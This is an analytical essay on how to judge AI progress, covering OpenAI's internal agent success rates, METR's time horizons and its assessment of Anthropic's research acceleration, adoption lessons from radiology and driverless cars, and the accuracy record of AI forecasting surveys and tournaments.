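In a September report, OpenAI explained how it estimates success. An AI agent classifies each task as a success or a failure where it can find evidence of the actual outcome, and OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The measure of difficulty is the estimated time a task would take a person. The November report used an updated version of this method.

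Leaving out the uncertain cases could change the success rate considerably. If 46 of 100 tasks with a clear outcome succeeded, and the classifier couldn't judge another 30, the true success rate for all 130 could be anywhere from 35% to 58%. The classifier may also count some failures as successes, because errors in research often come to light later. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

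In the September data, a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, so the two sets of numbers can't be combined into one trend.

The biggest difficulty in interpreting these success rates is that researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. If researchers delegate equal amounts of monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and inference code, where they succeed 25% of the time, the overall success rate is 52%. If researchers learn from experience and make monitoring 80% of what they delegate, the rate rises to 68%, even though the agents haven't improved at anything. The rate can also stay flat when a model improves, because researchers trust it with harder work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026)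 reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise since March.

A doubling in seven months is still hard to explain by delegation alone, particularly because the September report found that researchers handed over longer and higher-level tasks over time. OpenAI also has evidence that doesn't depend on a classifier. Posts have declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and as far as the company knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. One team has stopped holding its help sessions. People rarely stop asking colleagues for help unless they are getting it somewhere else, so the agents seem close to routine use for troubleshooting.

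Researchers' enthusiasm is weaker evidence. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a 2024 model. The programmers METR studied were also enthusiastic about AI while it was slowing them down. The OpenAI researchers also don't pay for their usage, which in October would have cost the median researcher $2,400 a day at customer prices. The bakery could not afford an agent for long at that price, however well it worked.

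### Minutes at work, hours on the benchmark

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that the famous charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. He bases this on the gap between a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours and METR's finding that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a week.

He used OpenAI's data, and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model, to estimate the 80% time horizon for real research tasks. It came to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. He found that benchmark trends would imply horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly six and nine hours.

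The 16-minute figure includes an adjustment in the agents' favour. Naam raised OpenAI's success rates because researchers sometimes set tasks that are ambiguous or have no solution, and because the agents' tools sometimes break. This is fair for measuring the model, but a customer would want the unadjusted figure, since her requests will be ambiguous and her tools will break too.

He accepts that part of the gap exists because METR doesn't time specialists, who might be as much as ten times faster. If they are, a six-hour benchmark task would take a Google researcher about 36 minutes. That leaves a gap of a factor of three or four, or about two doublings, which is roughly seven months of progress at METR's recent pace.

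Naam answers that the gap between work and the benchmark is growing, citing OpenAI's horizon at 80% success, which rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. This is the most important part of his case, because a lag by a constant factor would only delay each milestone, whereas a widening gap means that the benchmark trend is the wrong one to extend.

Whether it is widening seems to depend on the success rate. OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check, using the same kind of curve that METR fits and treating the two groups of tasks as taking about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes:

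| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3 times |

Two points aren't enough to tell whether the curve has the right shape, and the 80% figures are far shorter than the tasks used to estimate them. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he used more data and adjusted it. With those cautions, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on the benchmark, while the 80% horizon barely moved. One explanation is that the models got much better at long tasks but still fail at short ones for reasons that have little to do with length, such as a vague request or a missing password.

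Short tasks in these logs may also be unusually awkward, because researchers often do a five-minute job themselves when they know how, and give the agent the ones they don't understand.

Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had inferred very short timelines from the exponential growth of METR's horizons and other measures. The chart is good evidence that a nine-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean an office can hand nine-hour jobs to AI, but it is much weaker evidence against the more modest claim that AI is improving fast, because the same OpenAI data also show fast improvement.

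### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) seems at first to contradict Naam. It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration. METR's staff measured the 1.9-fold rise in the pace of the company's capability scores, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and AI use.

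The uncertainty is large. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways to analyse the index give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its progress since, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

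METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The estimate of the share due to AI is closer to a guess, and Anthropic's redactions stop outsiders from checking it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged this in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* but defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

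Anthropic's employees gave a far higher estimate of AI's effect. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, but the figure could in principle fit with a doubling for the company. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest, they would finish everything about twice as fast.

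An agent can also speed up research while failing at more than half of its tasks. Say a researcher has a three-hour task, and needs 10 minutes to explain it to an agent and 20 to check the result. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and she does the rest herself, the task takes her on average

0.5 + (0.54 × 3) = 2.1 hours

That saves her 30% of her time, and more if she does something else while the agent works. The saving depends on her spotting failures within 20 minutes, which an expert can often do but the bakery's owner can't. This matches what Anthropic's staff told METR, that most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting people and little from AI working autonomously.

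The two findings are compatible. Naam estimates the length of tasks that agents can reliably complete at OpenAI and Google, while METR estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. The findings would conflict if someone used METR's doubling to measure progress on all work. METR says its estimate may be too high partly because the index focuses on tasks with checkable answers, but it also notes that the index has sometimes understated the models' real-world effects.

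Naam agrees that AI is helping to improve AI, but calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

People still choose most research directions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton study, tested whether agents could do this. It gave them the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, thousands of dollars and plenty of computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions, but dropped them based on poor or artificial data. When their own reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of trying something else, and both stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had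 written them and may have preferred their own approach. But OpenAI's researchers make similar complaints about the agents' research judgement.

### Radiology

AI companies have been using capable agents for only a year or two. Radiology provides a longer record of what happens when a machine becomes good at a profession's central task.

In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, and both periods have now passed.

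The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised six medical devices with AI in 2015 and 223 in 2023, according to Stanford's AI Index for 2025. By mid-2025 the FDA's list included more than 900 for radiology, about three quarters of the total. Some of these devices clearly help. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that breast screening with AI detected 29% more cancers than standard screening and cut the number of readings by 44%.

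Demand for radiologists rose anyway. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that US radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025 and average pay had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, which uses hundreds of AI models, employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to the New York Times.

Part of the explanation is that radiologists spend a minority of their time looking at images, 36% in a study of Canadian hospitals that Mousa cites. They spent the rest on things like advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI had done all the image reading perfectly, each radiologist could have handled about 1.6 times as many patients, and hospitals could have used up that gain by ordering more scans. In practice the gain was smaller. Most tools look for a few specific conditions, many do worse at hospitals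 other than the ones that supplied their training images, and insurers and regulators have been reluctant to accept a reading made without a doctor.

Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair defence of his forecast about images, which the Swedish results support. It doesn't justify his career advice, which only made sense if reading images was nearly the whole job. Medical students who followed it would have missed a decade of rising pay, and patients would have waited longer for their scans.

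### Driverless cars

With driverless cars, the machine has to do the whole job, because a taxi with a person ready to take the wheel saves nobody's wages. Company leaders made many dated promises in the 2010s:

| Promise | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to use driverless cars | 2017 | Three years late, and then only in part of Phoenix |
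| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | 2017 | Missed |
| Ford, 2016: mass-produced driverless cars for ride services, with no steering wheel | 2021 | Missed; Ford gave up on the project in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides will be in driverless cars | 2021 | Missed |
| Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Missed |

The demonstrations behind these promises were real. By 2012, Google's cars had driven hundreds of thousands of miles on public roads, with a person at the wheel in case of trouble. The step from driving well nearly all the time to driving with nobody at the wheel took a long time. A car that needs human help once every 1,000 miles makes an impressive demonstration, but at that rate a fleet driving a million miles a week would need help 1,000 times a week.

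Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, was the first company to run a driverless taxi service. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that the company gives more than half a million rides a week. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable, but only a very large error in that choice would erase the gap.

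The record provides less evidence about deaths, which are much rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo has only now driven about that far.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch that was closed for construction, and one tried to get round highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops.

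The safety figures remain valid despite the suspension, since they cover far more ordinary driving than encounters with police roadblocks. But the suspension shows why an average isn't enough to judge whether a system is ready. A person who drives round a roadblock loses only her own licence, but Waymo's cars run much the same software, so one car's mistake is a reason to stop them all. By the definitions used here, driverless taxis are now routine on the city streets where Waymo operates. On freeways they were routine for passengers for about a year, until the cars met a situation they couldn't handle safely.

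### Why adoption can lag behind capability

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of better models from the development of useful products, and both from the spread of those products through the economy. That spread depends on how fast people and institutions change. Companies have to reorganise work, train staff, sort out liability and satisfy regulators, and a better model does little to speed this up. They mainly compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because owners at first just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when owners redesigned the building and the flow of work around many small motors.

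Narayanan applies the argument to Anthropic's figures on automated research. He points out that delegating a task isn't the same as automating it, and that automating every task isn't the same as automating the process that connects them. People can give AI any task they understand well enough to specify, but they still have to do the work between tasks, which remains a bottleneck. He cites programming as a precedent. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since more or less reached that point. They release software moderately faster and still need engineers, and he finds it unclear whether users are better off.

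Programming is also the best evidence against him. Going from using AI to write some code to using it for nearly all code within about a year is very fast adoption, even if the benefits have been slower to appear. Many programmers no longer want to work without AI. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

Thomas Kwa of METR argues from the growth in Anthropic's code that AI has plausibly more than doubled the speed of Anthropic's researchers, although others at METR disagree. Suppose coding used to take half of the researchers' time, and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before. Even instant coding could then at most double the amount of code they produce. If the amount rises by more than that, either the other work has sped up too or people are writing code they wouldn't have bothered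 with before. Someone who replied to Kwa describes the second case on their own team, which can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

Revenue growth also suggests fast adoption. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. He argues that prices, if anything, understate what AI is worth to customers, because competition from free models holds prices down. Revenue is better evidence than survey answers because customers have to spend money. But companies also pay for experiments that they later abandon, and revenue can grow very quickly from a small base while most work is done as before.

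Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that institutions slow the adoption of AI in fields such as medicine, but they are too confident if they expect the same in every field. Programmers could adopt AI quickly because they need no regulator's permission, can test the output in minutes and can undo most mistakes. Radiologists have none of these advantages. The argument only partly explains the delay in driverless cars, because adoption can also be slow when the technology doesn't work yet. Regulators and public opinion did slow the cars down, but for most of the 2010s nobody had a car that could safely drive itself, and changing the law would not have produced one.

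The bakery's tax agent falls between programming and radiology. The bakery's owner needs no licence to try it and can cancel next month, but she can't test a tax return the way a programmer tests code, and she is liable for mistakes that may not surface for years. She would therefore have good reason to wait longer than a programmer did before using an equally capable agent.

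## Surveys and forecasting tournaments

The organisers of surveys and forecasting tournaments put the same questions to many people, keep every answer and compare the answers with what happened. The results therefore don't depend on which predictions people happen to remember. Tournament organisers also score the participants and often pay them for accuracy. Many tournaments include superforecasters, people with a record of accurate probability forecasts on world events, who may know little about AI. Comparing their forecasts with those of specialists helps show which kind of expertise is more useful.

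### AI researchers in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. The 352 who replied estimated how many years it would be until each milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. So they were predicting demonstrations at most, and a milestone could count as feasible long before anyone could rely on AI to do it.

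In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) judged that 10 of the survey's 32 milestones had happened by February 2023, compared with about nine implied by the median forecasts. The surveyed researchers' Brier score was 0.19. It would have been a worse 0.26 or 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long or to arrive 1.5 times as fast. So they had the overall pace about right, though AI moved faster than they expected in writing and programming, and slower in games and robotics.

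A score of 0.19 is only slightly better than the 0.21 that someone could have scored by giving every milestone a 31% chance, knowing that 31% would happen but not which ones. Scoring the forecasts after six years also hides some of the worst misses. The typical researcher didn't expect AI to have an even chance of proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal until 2066. That forecast still looked sensible in 2023, but it was about 40 years too late.

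Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and about 740 researchers, most of them new. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their answers with events up to 2023. He counted nine milestones that had happened, all earlier than the group expected. The group had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had happened before the survey. For example, an AI program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the typical forecast for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey, met five more milestones that the researchers had thought were four to ten years away.

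Alexander suspects that most respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as three for something easy, five to ten for something harder and 50 for something very hard, rather than working out a date. If so, their predicted dates should move one year later with every year that passes. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, halfway between not moving and moving the full six. On this view, the 2016 group did well partly because the things that sounded five or ten years away happened to arrive on that schedule.

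### Contests with prizes

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid for a tournament on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Open Philanthropy (2023) found no overall bias, but the forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of AI papers. Some of the non-benchmark questions had little to do with AI, such as one about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations.

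Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a smaller contest in 2021. He asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind how well the best model would do by June 2022 on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and on the general-knowledge test MMLU. As Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* recounts, they expected MATH scores to rise from 7% to about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the best model got 68%. Steinhardt had thought their MATH forecasts were too optimistic. (On a test of recognising images that somebody has altered to fool the model, progress fell slightly short of the forecast.)

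The MATH result came from a single paper that appeared the day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%, so the forecast of 13% would have looked a little too high if the contest had ended two days earlier. The forecasters were wrong to treat such a jump as nearly impossible, but a contest with one deadline a year is a noisy way to judge them.

People can also learn from such a miss. In mid-2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following July, as probability distributions over scores. The actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both close to the middle.

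### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough comparison of experts and superforecasters began in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how it brought together 169 people from June to October to forecast threats to humanity and try to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that came about:

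| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but neither group did well. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a Brier score of 0.84 and the other group's forecast of 2.3% has a score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

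The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better record on AI may owe as much to this tendency to expect faster progress as to their greater knowledge of the field.

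Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual participants failed to beat two very simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, for which "no change" is a good answer, though it would have been a very poor one for the AI benchmarks. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but even the median didn't beat extending the trend.

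### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited its readers to forecast the next year. The 421 who took part were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | At the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
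|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
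| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These readers predicted benchmarks much better than the 2022 tournament's participants did, although they were forecasting one year ahead instead of three. They were almost exactly right on two of the five tests. One of those was RE-Bench, where the match was a little lucky because the final score covers only five of the seven tasks. Measured in log-odds, models made nearly twice as much progress as the readers expected on Cybench and about half as much on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, some readers had reasoned that companies wouldn't want to publish high hacking scores, so their forecasts depended on what companies would publish as well as what models could do. On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted 88% may have been higher than a programmer could honestly score, because OpenAI later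 found faulty problems in the test.

The revenue forecast was the biggest miss. The survey started from an outdated figure, OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, and the true total by December was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only about $19 billion.

Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

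The weapons forecast was low mainly because respondents doubted that AI could give beginners meaningful help. Epoch AI notes a similar result in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, where biology experts and superforecasters both drastically underestimated how much AI would help. In the laboratory trial with novices, however, AI helped less than many experts had expected. Companies also rate their own models, and may give a high rating out of caution rather than because they have proof. On present evidence, experts were slow to recognise what models knew about biology but overestimated how well beginners could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

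### Thirty years for a famous theorem

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024. It sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Todd reports that the surveyed researchers' median date for AI solving a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, on 8 September 2026, after thousands of agents had worked on it for 88 hours (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, 2026). Even if one sets that result aside because its paper and code do not match, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, less than two years after a survey whose median forecast was about 30 years.

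The people AI Impacts surveyed may not have been the best ones to ask. AI Impacts draws its sample from people who publish at academic conferences, and it thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The survey also came out only in September 2026, so its forecasts were more than 18 months old when most readers saw them.

Other forecasts were closer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. That was an easier target because substantial help would count.

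### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

This panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025, is the largest source of recent forecasts. It regularly questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry, superforecasters and members of the public. Few of its questions have formally closed, but several outcomes are already clear:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
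|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% (experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3 h 6 min by 8 May |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was above most of the panel) | 94% by September |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
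| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |

The Forecasting Research Institute collected answers from 20 April to 11 May. METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview three days before the survey ended, so the time-horizon forecast was out of date almost immediately.

The programming forecast was clearly too low, by what looks like an even wider margin, but the result is weak evidence that AI was five years ahead of schedule. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the experts didn't expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems at the time, so GPT-5.2 got 33% by solving five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them, so the gain was from three problems to five.

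Todd, a panel member, has explained why his early forecasts were too low. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, which made early gains look smaller than they were. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he says his forecasts improved.

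### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a story about how AI might develop through the end of 2027. In the story, AI takes over programming and then AI research, which quickly leads to superintelligence. It gives enough numbers with specific dates that its predictions can be checked, although many people dismissed it as science fiction.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compares the pace of actual progress with the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. For example, if the scenario had a score rising to a certain level in six months and it took nine, progress was at 67% of the predicted pace. The overall figure was about 65%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%, and OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion four months later than predicted. OpenAI's revenue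 was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the grade had risen to between 70% and 90% by August 2026. Some of the rise may come from their dropping older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, on which progress was slower than predicted. They think their biggest error was their prediction about public attention to AI. The AI Futures Project also concedes that, unlike in the story, China doesn't seem to have merged its AI companies' efforts into a national project.

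The grades depend heavily on judgement. In February, averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75%, or 84% using the median. For METR's time horizons, the pace was 104% or 66% of the predicted rate, depending on whether it was compared with the authors' model or with a graph they had published that contained an error. By any of these figures, *AI 2027* described the following 16 months better than most surveys did, although it overestimated the pace of progress while they underestimated it. Its most important claims, about AI automating its own research, can't be assessed yet because those events are set in 2027.

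The AI Futures Project's forecasters grew more cautious about their dates during 2025. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), however, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for full automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Eli Lifland's median in August was January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would take until at least 2070.

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as an AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo,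 the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their model had put the chance of such a large effect at under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. A surprise of that size is a good reason to doubt the model, but also a reason to doubt the measurement, which METR itself considers very uncertain.

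Lifland and colleagues support the new dates with several simple calculations, most of which point to 2027 or the first half of 2028. These calculations aren't independent, because several use Anthropic's figures and the same few people chose the assumptions. In August, three methods had also given similar results, which the authors found somewhat encouraging, but three months later they had changed their minds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

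### Where the errors point

From 2021 onwards, forecasters mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. Conservatism about all change would not explain this, because they overestimated green hydrogen, carbon capture and the growth of supercomputers. Another possible explanation is that AI improves quickly on tests while the world takes little notice. Public concern fits this explanation, since both the AI Digest's readers and *AI 2027* overestimated it, but revenue grew much faster than even forecasters who were already enthusiastic about AI had expected.

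The simplest explanation for the low benchmark forecasts, and the one Todd gives for his own, is that progress sped up. People who averaged the old trend with the new, or drew a straight line through percentages, forecast too little progress. If progress slowed, the same methods would produce forecasts that are too high, so always adding a few years of progress to forecasts would be a mistake.

The figure for public concern may partly reflect the survey question, which was to name the country's most important problem. An American can be very worried about AI and still answer "inflation". The AI Futures Project suspects it chose a poor measure, because AI seems much more prominent than it was a year ago but the poll shows no change.

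### Wording, judging and double counting

AI Impacts has asked about human-level AI in two ways. One asks when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asks when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first. These are the median answers:

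| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the 2023 round had 2,778 participants, so the gap between 2042 and 2098 isn't due to a small sample. The dates for tasks have moved 19 years closer since 2016, which is good evidence that researchers have become more optimistic. But a respondent whose answer depends this much on the question doesn't have a settled view of either date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that changing the framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

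Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a year or a probability. Levermore notes that in 2016, when asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-40 song, researchers gave a date ten years away. When Grace asked instead for the probability that it would happen within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%.

A summary can also change the meaning of a forecast. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked panellists to forecast how the panel would judge the progress by then, and the institute later corrected the claim. The two claims are very different, because a panellist who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would also be sure that most of the panel would not.

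Even when everyone understands a question, they may disagree about whether the event has happened. Levermore counted 10 of the 2016 milestones as met but thought the right number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. Alexander lists 11 as met in one table and 9 in another because he treats transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video differently. The Riemann proof doesn't by itself settle Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), because the question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median answer, from only 17 forecasters, was December 2035. If journals are slow to publish the proof, these forecasters could still score well despite being wrong by nine years about when AI would solve the problem.

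The record is also smaller than the number of questions suggests. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament missed four AI results, to which they had given chances of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If these were independent, the chance of all four happening would be

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.00003

or about 1 in 32,000, which would be damning. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If the results always came together, the chance could be as high as the smallest of the four, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The truth lies somewhere in between, and probably a good deal nearer to one big miss than to four separate ones. The same thing happens between studies. Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament both used MATH and MMLU, and the 2025 and 2026 forecasts all depended on whether the faster trend would continue.

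### Whom to trust

The record favours forecasting a benchmark score a year or so ahead by extending the recent trend on a suitable scale, then checking the result against the median forecast of a group that follows AI closely. The AI Digest's readers did well this way, but one year is limited evidence. Large surveys of AI researchers deserve much less weight. Their 2022 answers had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the order in which AI reached milestones, so people who work in one area of AI evidently don't always keep track of the rest.

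Choosing between experts and superforecasters is harder. The experts' forecasts about AI were clearly better in 2022, but by 2026 the superforecasters on the institute's panel expected faster progress than the experts did. The superforecasters expected models to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. Given how fast time horizons have grown, the superforecasters' date looks the best of the three, though it may still be too late.

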